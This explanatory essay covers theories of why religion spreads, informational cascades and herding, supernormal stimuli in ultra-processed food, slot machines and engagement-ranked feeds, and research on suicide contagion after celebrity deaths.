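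### Why gods are easy to imagine and remember

The anthropologists Pascal Boyer and Scott Atran explain religion by starting with the believer's mind instead of the group. People are quick to suspect that someone is behind an unexplained noise, because mistaking the wind for a prowler does little harm and the opposite mistake can be fatal. They also constantly work out what others know and want, and can easily do the same for someone they cannot see. On this view, religion needs no special instinct, because gods and ghosts come naturally to minds that evolved to deal with predators and other people.

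Boyer adds that religious ideas tend to depart from ordinary expectations in one striking way. A ghost walks through walls but otherwise remembers, resents and wants things as a person does. The exception makes the idea memorable, and people can fill in everything else from ordinary knowledge. An idea with a dozen exceptions would be too hard to reason about. This is an example of the rebuilding that Sperber describes.

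Boyer and Charles Ramble tested recall in France, Gabon and Nepal in 2001, using stories with invented oddities that did not belong to any religion the participants knew. People remembered violations of basic expectations, such as a person who can pass through solid objects, better than milder oddities. The pattern was similar in all three countries. In 2006 Norenzayan, Atran and colleagues found that after a week people best remembered lists that mixed a few such violations with many ordinary ideas. They also found that well-known tales collected by the Brothers Grimm were more likely than obscure ones to have this mixture.

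Memory may explain why certain ideas about gods survive, but not why people worship one god and treat another as a character in a story. Most educated people can describe Zeus, but hardly anyone worships him. Henrich argues that learners look for evidence that others' beliefs are sincere. A child who sees adults fast, give away money or endure pain for a god has good reason to think they really believe in that god. If Henrich is right, demanding rituals help to pass on belief as well as to screen out freeloaders.

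Boyer has also tried to explain moralising religion without appealing to cooperation. He and Nicolas Baumard argued that it arose in the first millennium BC as people became more affluent and took a longer view of their lives. The 2019 study, despite its faults, is better evidence against this idea than against Norenzayan's, because gaps in the record can make a belief look younger than it is, but not older. In it, Whitehouse and colleagues found that by about 2800 BC in Egypt and about 2200 BC in Mesopotamia, people believed in gods or forces that punished wrongdoing.

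### Dawkins's virus and Blackmore's retreat

Dawkins argues that many features of religion protect the belief without benefiting the believer. In *The Selfish Gene* he gave the threat of hell as an example, since a frightened person will hold on to the doctrine and teach it to others. He also noted that a gene for celibacy would soon die out, but the idea of a celibate priesthood could spread if priests without families spend more time winning and instructing believers. In his later essay on viruses of the mind he added that many faiths treat belief without evidence as a virtue, which discourages people from checking what they believe.

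Religions can spread in this way whether or not anyone benefits. In a commentary on the moralising-gods dispute, the historian Alan Strathern points out that a god who promises only victory loses credibility after a defeat, but one who also promises justice in the afterlife does not. He notes that this could give a religion an advantage over its rivals without making the society that adopts it any stronger.

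Yet Dawkins also observed that people overwhelmingly hold their parents' religion, which fits poorly with the comparison to a virus. When a belief passes from parent to child, its success depends on its carriers having children, whereas the most harmful parasites usually spread between strangers.

Blackmore had agreed with Dawkins for years that religion was a virus of the mind, but in 2010 she wrote in the *Guardian* that she no longer thought so after hearing new evidence at a conference on explaining religion. The religion scholar Michael Blume presented figures from 82 countries in which people who worshipped more than once a week had an average of 2.5 children, compared with 1.7 for those who never worshipped. Other speakers described experiments in which people who were religious, or had been reminded of religion, cheated less and cooperated more. Blackmore concluded that the word "virus"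 did not apply unless one stretched it to include things that help their hosts, though she continued to defend the idea of memes in general.

Frequent worshippers have 2.5 children per couple, or 1.25 per parent. Ignoring early deaths, they could lose a fifth of their children to other ways of life and still replace themselves (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). People who never worship have only 0.85 children each, so their numbers fall unless they gain recruits from religious families. By the standard of reproduction, unbelief now looks more like a parasite than religion does.

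Few unbelievers would feel harmed by that, and Blackmore's evidence proves less about religion than she thought. Women who leave school early or live in the countryside tend to worship more and have more children, so religion may account for only part of the gap. Many people also return to church after having children. And a selfish meme that spread mainly through families would also get believers to raise large ones. High fertility is evidence that religion does not reduce believers' reproduction, but it doesn't show whether the mothers wanted so many children or were better off for having them. Reports of the cooperation experiments have also become more cautious since 2010, and *Gods are watching and so what?* describes even the effect in the 15-society study as small, though robust.

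### Whether believers are happier

Surveys of wellbeing are more direct evidence of whose interests religion serves. In the United States, religious people are on average somewhat more satisfied with their lives. The Pew Research Center reported in 2019 that 36 per cent of Americans who attended services at least monthly said they were very happy, compared with 25 per cent of those with no religion. Believers who seldom attended were no happier than unbelievers, which suggests that belief alone adds little to happiness.

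Chaeyoon Lim and Robert Putnam found in 2010 that friendships within the congregation explained much of the benefit of attending religious services. Americans who attended regularly and had close friends there were more satisfied with their lives than other people, but regular attenders without friends there were not. Friends elsewhere did not fully make up for this, so a congregation may offer something that other friendships do not, perhaps a shared sense of purpose.

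The benefit also depends on where people live, and is smaller where the state or the market provides security. A 2011 article by Ed Diener, Louis Tay and David Myers used polls from more than 150 countries. In countries where many people faced hunger and short lives, religious people reported more social support, respect and wellbeing than others. In prosperous and secure countries, where fewer people were religious, the two groups reported similar levels. Diener and colleagues thought this could explain why people were leaving religion in rich countries even though it is associated with happiness worldwide.

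Belief may also look beneficial in surveys of devout countries because unbelievers there are unhappy about other people's disapproval. Surveys of current believers omit people who found their religion unbearable and left. And people who have learned to expect little may report being content, as the widows near Calcutta apparently did. Even so, the evidence makes it hard to maintain that religion generally makes its followers miserable, as one would expect on the parasite account. The evidence also fits Singh's view that people keep what seems to serve their goals and give it up when something else serves them equally well.

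### One religion, several explanations

All three accounts can be right about different parts of the same religion. In Christianity, the by-product account has its best evidence in the idea of an unseen person who knows what people are thinking. The ordinary workings of the mind explain most of this idea, and similar beings appear in societies that have little else in common, whether or not their gods are useful to them.

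Weekly worship, fasting and mutual aid are more plausible adaptations. They bring people together and show who is committed. The commune records and the surveys of churchgoers suggest that members gain from such practices under some conditions, and the gain seems largest where life is insecure and nobody else provides help. But the historical evidence does not support the larger claim that moral gods made civilisation possible.

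The parasite account works best for rules whose main effect is to spread or protect the religion, such as a duty to convert strangers, a ban on reading critics or celibacy for clergy devoted to teaching. Even these rules need not harm most believers. A missionary may find the work satisfying, and a celibate priest gives up having children, but this doesn't necessarily harm his parishioners.

Sometimes a single doctrine needs two explanations. Belief in hell may restrain people from cheating strangers, as the coin games suggest, and it may also keep believers from leaving, as Dawkins argued. The effect depends on who is threatened, since the threat of hell for thieves protects other people's property, while the threat of hell for doubters mainly protects the doctrine. If threatening doubters helps religions to spread even where it does nothing for cooperation or happiness, Dawkins was right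 about that part of religion, though not about the whole.

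## How sensible people copy one another into harmful choices

A population can settle on a harmful choice even if everyone in it is honest, wants to choose well and reasons correctly. Two economics papers reached this result in 1992. Banerjee (1992) called it herding in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described an informational cascade, which begins when people have good reason to copy earlier choices whatever their own evidence suggests. The people in these models weigh everything they know, unlike the copiers in Rogers' paradox, who imitate at random.

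### One choice after another

Suppose villagers decide one at a time whether to take a new remedy, which is equally likely to help or to harm. Each villager has one private piece of evidence, called a signal, such as how a cousin elsewhere fared with the remedy. A signal is correct 60 per cent of the time. Villagers can see what earlier villagers chose, but not their signals or how the remedy affected them.

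Ada chooses first and has only her signal to go on. It is favourable, so she takes the remedy. Ben can work out her signal from her choice. If his own is also favourable, he takes the remedy too. If it is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Clara sees that both of them took it. Ada's signal must have been favourable and Ben's probably was, so the odds are 12 to 7 that the remedy helps. An unfavourable signal of her own would lower the odds only to 8 to 7, so Clara takes the remedy whatever her signal is. Everyone after her knows this, so they learn nothing from her choice, are in the same position as she was, and take the remedy too. Two refusals at the start would lead everyone after them to refuse. If Ada and Ben choose differently, their choices cancel out and Clara follows her own signal, as Ada did.

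| Ada's signal | Ben's signal | Chance | Result after two choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 36% | Correct cascade |
| Right | Wrong | 24% | Correct cascade or none, depending on Ben's coin |
| Wrong | Right | 24% | Wrong cascade or none, depending on Ben's coin |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16% | Wrong cascade |

After two people, then, the chance of a correct cascade is 48 per cent, of a wrong one 28 per cent, and of none 24 per cent. Where no cascade has started, the next two villagers repeat the process, and after ten people the chance that there is still no cascade is below 0.1 per cent. Correct and wrong cascades keep the ratio of 48 to 28, so about 63 per cent of villages end up right and 37 per cent wrong. If signals are right with probability *p*, the share of villages that end up right is:

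*p*(*p* + 1) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²)

Even when signals are right 90 per cent of the time, 6 per cent of villages go wrong.

A villager who ignored everyone else would be right 60 per cent of the time, so watching others adds only about 3 percentage points. If 101 villagers announced their signals before anyone chose, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. The villagers together have enough information to choose well, but once a cascade starts, their choices no longer reveal their signals.

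Banerjee gives an example of how much information a group can waste. A hundred people are choosing between two restaurants, and at first they all very slightly prefer restaurant A. Then 99 of them receive a signal that B is better, and one receives a signal that A is. If that one person chooses first, they choose A. The second person's signal cancels out the first person's, so the second person falls back on the slight initial preference and also chooses A. Everyone else reasons the same way, and all hundred eat at A.

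Following an expert can make a group's choices worse. Suppose Ada's signals are right 61 per cent of the time and everyone else's 60 per cent. Ben now has reason to copy her every time, so the whole village acts on her signal alone and is right 61 per cent of the time instead of 63. Copying skilled people helps to spread useful techniques, as Henrich argues, but a group can lose by deferring too early to someone who knows only slightly more. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) notes that some courts guard against this. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority.

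### What people do in experiments

In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in the laboratory. Participants took turns drawing a ball from an urn in private and then announcing a guess about which of two mixtures the urn held. Most of them reasoned as the theory predicts, but many others relied mainly on their own draw, as Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) report in *How fragile are information cascades?*

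Later experiments confirmed that people often copy too little. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker 2010) combined the results of 13 of them. On average, participants went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although they would have gained by doing so at any odds better than even. Most participants failed to follow others when that was the better choice.

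Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment with the same title, argued that Weizsäcker had overstated the problem. Weizsäcker had used the data to estimate how reliable the signals were, while the participants knew the true figure. Using the true figure and a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions, they found that people who should have followed others did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with Weizsäcker's 44 per cent. People still leaned towards their own signals, but they lost little by it, earning 87 per cent of what the best choices would have paid.

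This stubbornness can benefit everyone else, because when someone goes against the crowd, later people learn something about that person's signal. Peres and colleagues proved that a population can avoid getting stuck in a wrong cascade if some people always act on their own signals, even if nobody knows who they are. By their formula, when signals are right 60 per cent of the time, learning is fastest in the long run if roughly the first hundred people do this, but only about one in a hundred by the time 10,000 people have chosen. The experiments therefore suggest that real groups make fewer lasting mistakes than the basic model predicts. Outside the laboratory, however, people often assume that others know more than they do, which makes them more willing to copy.

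In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts examined how copying affects what becomes popular. They set up a website where 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others among eight "worlds", each of which began with no downloads. These participants could also see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, but only in their own world.

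The most popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than among participants who chose independently, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. When Salganik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the songs listed in order of popularity, success became both more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs, as measured by their popularity among the independent participants, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

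Salganik and colleagues describe this behaviour as similar to a cascade but not identical to one. Participants could hear a song before downloading it, and they were not all looking for the same answer. The experiment is better evidence about popularity than about harm. Someone who saw only one of the eight worlds might conclude that its hits became popular because they were better songs. Historians usually face the same difficulty, because they have only one course of events to study.

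### Other reasons to follow the crowd

People also follow others for reasons that have little to do with learning from them. Some dislike being different, or expect to be punished for it. Others benefit from making the same choice as everyone else, like people who stay on a social media platform because their friends use it. A speculator may buy shares that seem overpriced, hoping to sell them for even more. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that their model does not directly describe financial bubbles, because each purchase raises the price and makes it more expensive to copy earlier buyers.

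Credible evidence of harm helps to tell these cases apart. In a cascade, people copy others only because they think the choice is probably a good one, so they stop once they learn otherwise. Chinese mothers already knew that foot-binding hurt their daughters, but according to Mackie, families could not safely give it up until others did too. Speculators who learn that a share is worthless may keep it as long as they expect to find a buyer.

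Behaviour is a poorer guide to why people copy one another. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people often agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. They may have been responding to social pressure, as many readers think, or treating the others' answers as evidence, as Bikhchandani and colleagues note. People can also have several motives at once.

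Decisions about kidney transplants fit the cascade model unusually well. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* reports that patients refuse good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue refused them. Patients gain nothing by copying a stranger's refusal, and nobody punishes them for accepting the kidney, but they suspect that the stranger had a good reason to refuse it.

### Why cascades break easily

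A cascade with a million followers may be based on no more evidence than one with three. When Clara's own signal was unfavourable, she took the remedy at odds of only 8 to 7 in its favour. The millionth villager with an unfavourable signal faces the same odds, because nobody in between has added any information. If a public report, no more reliable than one villager's signal, then counts against the remedy, the odds for a villager whose own signal is also unfavourable fall to 16 to 21. She refuses, and others learn from her refusal.

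Occasional public information can therefore help a great deal. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated its effect when each person's signal is right 75 per cent of the time. Without public reports, 81 per cent of populations are making the right choice by the thousandth person. This rises to 86 per cent with an average of one report per thousand people and to 98 per cent with ten, even though each report is only as reliable as one person's signal.

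A cascade can also end when people merely suspect that conditions have changed, because they start consulting their own signals again. In another of their examples, there is a 5 per cent chance that the right choice has changed, but a more than 9 per cent chance that people switch. Customs can therefore change more often than the conditions they are meant to suit.

A reversal of this kind happened in a New Mexico village. None of its 84 corn growers planted a new hybrid in 1945, but 60 per cent did in 1947 because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 only 3 per cent still planted it, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a mistaken cascade had corrected itself. A simpler explanation is that the growers tried the corn and did not like it. Either way, the mistake was short-lived because everyone could taste the result.

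### Removing children's tonsils

For decades, surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children more or less routinely. The physician Eugene Robin considered most of these operations unnecessary and reported that some children died from them. Bikhchandani and colleagues, who cite Robin, propose that the practice spread as a cascade, with doctors copying one another because few could keep up with the research.

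Differences in tonsillectomy rates between places support this. In 1938 some English regions had half the national rate and others had three times the national rate, and the only explanation anyone could find was differences in medical opinion. In the late 1960s and 1970s, surgeons in New England performed the operation six times as often as those in Sweden. Doctors had adopted the operation without a controlled study to justify it. Rates would vary in this way if the first doctors in each area happened to favour or reject the operation and others followed them.

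The cascade model explains less well why the operation lasted. Under the model, modest contrary evidence should have been enough to unsettle the practice, yet doctors continued it for decades even though an official English committee dismissed it as "a routine prophylactic ritual". The model also assumes that doctors set aside their own evidence, but Bikhchandani and colleagues do not show that surgeons privately doubted the operation.

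A surgeon's own experience could have been as misleading as the experience of the healer who bled patients. Parents tend to seek help when a child has had an unusually bad run of sore throats, and such runs often end without treatment. Deaths were probably rare enough that many surgeons never saw one. In a pure cascade, a surgeon who had never heard what colleagues did would judge by the evidence and might well not operate. If feedback was misleading, even that surgeon would start operating and see no reason to stop.

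The most likely explanation for the regional differences is that doctors picked up local habits from one another and kept them because their results seemed good. Misleading feedback alone does not explain the differences, because children presumably recovered from sore throats in much the same way everywhere. Surgeons' fees and parents' expectations may also have contributed, and the evidence Bikhchandani and colleagues present does not rule this out.

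### Harm that comes late or stays hidden

Feedback can fail even when people report their results promptly and honestly. In *Taking the road less traveled by*, Cao, Han and Hirshleifer (2011) studied a model in which people tell one another how past choices turned out. They often converge on a poor choice because they learn only about what someone has tried. If the first few villagers take a remedy that helps a little, later villagers have good reason to take it too, and nobody may ever test an alternative that would help twice as much. These cascades of copying sometimes break up without outside news, but a population can still spend a long time on the worse option.

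Harmful choices are harder to correct when the harm is delayed. Someone deciding whether to take up a habit that causes disease after 30 years sees many users who seem well and few who are ill. By the time the first users fall ill, a generation may have copied them, so the survival bound offers little protection.

Neighbours may also hear about everyone who takes a remedy but not about those who considered it and decided against it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* describes a model in which people see only how many others have adopted something and do not know how many chose before them. In a large population, a cascade of adoption then starts whether the choice is good or bad. Refusal cannot catch on in the same way, because nobody sees it. If people have some idea of how many others have already decided, they can infer from a low number of adopters that many refused.

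A cascade can also become much harder to break when people treat copied opinions as independent. Suppose a newcomer to the village sees ten people take the remedy and assumes that each relied on a separate signal. She will put the odds that it helps at about 58 to 1, when they are really 12 to 7. If she then reads the unfavourable report and receives an unfavourable signal of her own, she will still put the odds at about 26 to 1 and take the remedy.

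## Products designed to exceed what human appetites evolved for

People often go on overeating or scrolling through their phones when they know they would be better off stopping. An informational cascade doesn't explain this, because it ends when people learn that they have chosen badly. One explanation is that some products stimulate human appetites more strongly than anything did in the environment where those appetites evolved.

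### Supernormal stimuli

The idea of a supernormal stimulus, biologists' term for an exaggerated version of a natural cue, comes from the zoologist Niko Tinbergen's experiments on gulls. *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication* explains that when a gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, the parent regurgitates food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near the tip than at a parent's bill. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* describes another classic case, in which adult birds preferred to sit on a gigantic cube, although it was the wrong shape and colour for an egg.

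Such mistakes are possible because natural selection shapes an animal's responses only to objects it meets. No gull has a bill like a striped red rod, so preferring one did chicks no harm. It is less clear why chicks prefer this particular rod. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod might look the way a parent's bill first looks to a chick crouching in the nest, but *Pecking response in Lesser Black-backed Gull chicks Larus fuscus* found little support for this.

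The most famous gull experiment is less solid than textbooks suggest. Tinbergen tested how the presence, colour and position of the red spot affected pecking. The biologist Carel ten Cate compared the original data with Tinbergen's later publications and, in an abstract reproduced by Machteld (2013), reports sizeable discrepancies in how Tinbergen described the experiment and its outcome. He considers whether Tinbergen's expectations influenced these descriptions. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues repeated and extended the experiments in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009). The discrepancies concern the natural red spot, so they do not undermine the separate finding about the striped rod.

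A cue that looks exaggerated to a researcher may also fail to work. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* tested whether the begging calls of cuckoo chicks would make barn swallows bring more food. The calls did not increase feeding, and male swallows fed their young less often when they heard them.

Calling a product a harmful supernormal stimulus requires evidence of three things: people respond to it because of an evolved tendency, it offers a cue beyond the natural range that draws a stronger response, and the response leaves them worse off by some stated standard. Perfume may well meet the first two conditions without harming anyone.

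### Ultra-processed food

Researchers have tested food more thoroughly than any other product of this kind. Ultra-processed foods, such as soft drinks, many breakfast cereals and most ready meals, consist mostly of cheap industrial ingredients and additives. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019), 20 adults lived in a hospital research ward for four weeks and ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for two, in random order. The researchers served about twice as much food as people needed, matched the two diets for calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre, and told participants to eat as much or as little as they liked.

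People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other. Yet they rated the meals on both diets about equally pleasant and reported similar hunger and fullness. The gull chicks, by contrast, were more strongly attracted to the exaggerated object.

Participants ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 calories a minute. At that rate, someone who spent ten minutes on each of three daily meals would eat 510 more calories, close to the difference observed. The match is partly luck, since differences in eating speed explained only about a fifth of the variation between participants. Excluding drinks, the ultra-processed food also had about 85 per cent more calories per gram. The researchers had matched the diets' overall calorie density by dissolving fibre in drinks,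 which do little to make people feel full.

Later trials tried to separate these causes. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets that they liked equally and that had the same calorie density. One diet consisted of foods whose texture makes people eat slowly. People ate 369 fewer calories a day on that diet than on the other, though their weight did not differ between the two.

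Hall described interim results from another trial in an interview with Liebman of *Nutrition Action*. People ate about 1,000 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet than on a minimally processed one when the ultra-processed food was dense in calories and often "hyperpalatable", meaning that it combined fat with sugar, fat with salt, or carbohydrates with salt. They still overate, though perhaps by less, when the food was dense but seldom hyperpalatable. They did not overeat when it was low in calorie density and seldom hyperpalatable, although it still contained many additives.

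These results support the criticism in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* (Louie, 2026) that the diets in such trials differ in more than processing, so the trials can't show that processing itself does the harm. The criticism matters less for the claim about appetite. If soft, dense food lets people swallow several hundred extra calories before they feel full, an evolved control on eating has failed, however the food was processed. But the failure is mainly in the signal to stop eating, so the comparison with Tinbergen's rod is loose.

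Food companies can also make ultra-processed food that does much less harm. For *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025), Dicken, Jassil and colleagues delivered food to the homes of 55 overweight adults in England who usually got about two thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food. Participants ate an ultra-processed diet and a minimally processed diet for eight weeks each, with a four-week break between them. Both diets followed the British government's nutritional advice.

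They lost 2.06 per cent of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one. They also found cravings easier to control on the minimally processed diet. Triglycerides (a type of fat in the blood) were lower on the minimally processed diet, but LDL cholesterol was lower on the ultra-processed one. About nine in ten participants were women and all worked for one hospital trust, so the results may not hold for everyone. Neither this trial nor Hall's lasted long enough to show an effect on disease.

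### Gambling machines

Slot machines pay out unpredictably, and both people and laboratory animals are slow to give up activities that reward them unpredictably. This persistence helps a forager, who would go hungry if she left a good patch after finding three bare bushes, and who learns more about the patch the longer she searches it. A slot machine player learns nothing by continuing, because each result is independent of the last.

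The speed of play affects a gambler's losses as much as the odds do. Suppose a slot machine returns an average of 92 cents for every dollar bet. A person who bets a dollar every six seconds makes 600 bets an hour and loses an average of $48. At one bet every 30 seconds, the average loss would be $9.60. Many machines also let players bet on several lines at once and flash lights for any payout, even when a player bets a dollar and gets only 40 cents back.

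Gambling clearly harms some people. The American Psychiatric Association recognises gambling disorder as an addiction, in which people keep gambling despite the damage it does them. The diagnosis does not show how much of the damage comes from the machines' design, because people inclined to gamble heavily may seek out the fastest machines. To measure that, researchers would have to vary the speed or the false wins for similar groups of players.

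### Feeds that rank posts by engagement

Most social media companies rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely each user is to click on, reply to or linger over them. The psychologist William Brady and colleagues have proposed that this ranking exploits biases in how people learn from one another, because people pay special attention to information that is prestigious, moral, emotional or about their own group. Copying prestigious people usually helps learners, as Henrich argues, but a feed can supply far more information of these kinds than any village did.

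Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's feed gave people what they said they wanted. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten posts in the ranked feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see more posts like each one, without knowing which feed it came from.

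| Ranked feed compared with most recent posts | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Users' wish to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Users' wish to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Internal tests at Twitter had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues found that users also slightly preferred this feed across all posts. They found a modest gap between what holds users' attention and what users say they want, but only for political posts.

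Asking users what they want does not remove the problem either. Milli and colleagues built a feed from posts that users said they valued, and it contained less anger. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People may sincerely want to read such attacks and still be worse off for reading them.

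The study covered two weeks in February 2023, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also measured reactions to single posts, and those reactions may fade. It does not show whether feeds damage society as a whole.

### Whether people are buying what they value

Economists commonly infer what people value from what they choose. On this view, someone who buys crisps or spends two hours on Instagram has judged it worth the money or the time, and a researcher who calls it a mistake is only expressing a different taste. A strong habit is not necessarily evidence of a mistake, since people can form habits they are glad to have.

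Food gives this view some support. In Hall's trial, the ingredients for 2,000 calories a day cost $106 a week for the ultra-processed meals and $151 for the unprocessed ones. Ready-made food also saves time. Participants in the British trial preferred the flavours of the ultra-processed diet. Ten withdrew while eating the minimally processed diet and none while eating the ultra-processed one, even though the researchers delivered all the food free.

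But the same view does not easily explain the extra 508 calories. Cost and convenience cannot explain them, because everyone in the ward ate free meals that someone else had cooked. People on the ultra-processed diet gained weight but reported no more pleasure or satisfaction. Although they chose to eat the meals, it is doubtful that they chose to eat that much more.

Better evidence comes from commitment devices, which people use to restrict their own future choices. A person who always does what they judge best has no reason to want one. In *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song review their 2020 experiment, in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. Some could also use the app to set daily limits that took effect the next day.

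Of the participants given a feature for limiting their own social media use, 89 per cent set limits, though nobody paid them to. Over 12 weeks, the group given the feature spent 22 minutes a day less on social media than people without it. They would pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. Separately, the researchers paid people for three weeks to use social media less. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day and was still 12 minutes a day below the comparison group's six weeks after the payments ended, so people scroll partly out of habit.

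Allcott and colleagues estimate from these results that people would use social media for 48 fewer minutes a day, a 31 per cent reduction, if they had no self-control problems. Participants also regularly underestimated their future use, which makes it hard to argue that they had foreseen the habit and accepted it.

About 40 per cent of participants wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, while 42 per cent wanted no change. Only 19 per cent thought their phone made their life worse. Cutting back improved concentration but had no statistically significant effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

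Allcott and colleagues recruited participants through Facebook advertisements and guided them through setting the limits. Few people use the similar tools already on their phones. The researchers argue that this is because those tools are hard to find, and most let users override a limit immediately, when the temptation is strongest. A defender of consumer choice could instead take the low use as evidence that most users are content.

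Overuse of social media costs people in the United States an estimated $20 billion a year. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. If these figures are right, people would lose more from having no social media than they lose from overusing it.

Such totals leave out the pressure that users put on one another. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Leonardo Bursztyn and others, who found that some users would prefer a platform not to exist but stay on it for fear of missing out. Their choices show only that they would rather join than be left out. Chinese parents who bound their daughters' feet may likewise have preferred a world without the custom. Some American parents have responded as the Chinese reformers did, with a joint pledge. Parents who sign Wait Until 8th promise not to give their children smartphones before the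 end of eighth grade, when children are about 14. The pledge takes effect only once ten families from the same school grade have signed.

### Deliberate search for what sells

A company can deliberately search for a more compelling product, whereas, if Hofhuis and Boudry are right, nobody designed the beliefs that made witch hunts so large. In an A/B test, the company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and keeps the one that does better on some measure, such as time spent. If it finds one change a month that adds 1 per cent to viewing time, viewing time rises by 13 per cent in a year and 82 per cent in five. Competition between groups, by contrast, takes centuries to spread a useful custom.

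The engineers don't have to understand why a change works or intend any harm. Allcott and colleagues distinguish features that people would choose in advance from features that they use but would prefer not to have. Both kinds increase time spent, so a company that measures only time will keep both. Companies have reason to exploit only the weaknesses that make them money. A company that sells advertising, for example, earns more when people struggle to put down their phones.

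Courts have begun to examine how deliberately companies sought such designs. In March 2026, in the first of thousands of such cases to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

It is less certain that food companies set out to defeat people's sense of fullness. Hall points to a simpler cause. American farms produce about 15,000 calories of maize, soy, wheat and rice per person per day, and manufacturers turn some of this surplus into cheap ingredients. Soft, dense food may have begun as a by-product of cheap ingredients and long shelf life, and companies may have made more of it because it sold well, which would be closer to blind selection than to deliberate design.

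In either case the survival bound gives customers little protection, because a company can profit for decades from a product that harms them slowly. It can also advertise for new customers even if no user would recommend the product.

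## The spread of suicide, eating disorders and psychogenic illness

People who overeat or scroll for too long usually get some pleasure from it, but it is much harder to see what anyone gains from suicide, an eating disorder or a sudden loss of control over their movements. All three can become more common after people see or hear about others who are affected, so they are a good test of whether something can spread from person to person while plainly harming the people it spreads to.

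### Telling contagion from coincidence

Cases can cluster even if nobody has influenced anyone else. A shared cause, such as the closure of a town's main employer, may drive many people to despair at once. People also tend to choose friends like themselves, so two friends may fall ill because both were already vulnerable.

When similar people become friends, illness can cluster among them in a way that looks very much like contagion. Suppose that one in ten pupils at a school is severely distressed. These pupils have a 10 per cent chance of developing some illness within a year, and the others have a 0.5 per cent chance, so the average risk is 1.45 per cent. Suppose also that everyone has the same number of friends, and that half of the distressed pupils' friends are distressed too. Even if the illness never spreads from one pupil to another, the friends of a pupil who falls ill have an average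 risk of about 3.9 per cent, nearly three times the school's average.

Researchers can check for this by recording how vulnerable people were before they became friends. To rule out shared causes, they can compare the weeks before and after an event, or look for details that people could have learned only from a particular source. Randomly assigning who sees a story rules out both explanations, but researchers can ethically do this only with stories they expect to be harmless or helpful.

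### Suicide after a celebrity's death

In 1974 the sociologist David Phillips compared suicide rates after front-page reports of a suicide with the rates expected from periods without such reports. He found that rates rose after the reports, and rose more when newspapers gave the story more space. Marsden's *Operationalising Memetics* presents this work as a model for testing whether behaviour spreads as memes do. Critics of Phillips replied that national totals cannot show whether the people who died had seen the reports.

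Phillips called the pattern the Werther effect, after Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero takes his own life. Several cities banned the book because they feared readers would imitate him. But the evidence that it caused a wave of suicides is weak. Nobody kept reliable figures at the time, and newspapers in German-speaking countries linked only a handful of deaths to the book, though they published many articles warning of its influence. Phillips wrote that nobody had conclusively shown widespread imitation.

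The modern evidence is much better. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, combined 14 studies of suicides after the media reported a celebrity's death by suicide. Suicides in the general population rose by 13 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 18 per cent), typically over the following four weeks. The rise was 17 per cent in studies of entertainers and 8 per cent in studies of other public figures. Five studies of suicide reporting in general found no clear effect, perhaps because they counted harmful and helpful articles together.

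The true effect of celebrity deaths may be smaller than 13 per cent. The pattern of results suggests that some studies that found no effect were never published. Three of the 14 studies also concerned the same actor, and when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues kept only one of those three, the estimate fell to 10 per cent. Results varied widely between studies. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect* cites a 4.7 per cent increase in suicides after 109 celebrity deaths in Japan, while Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, found a 16.4 per cent increase within a day of reports of a celebrity suicide in South Korea.

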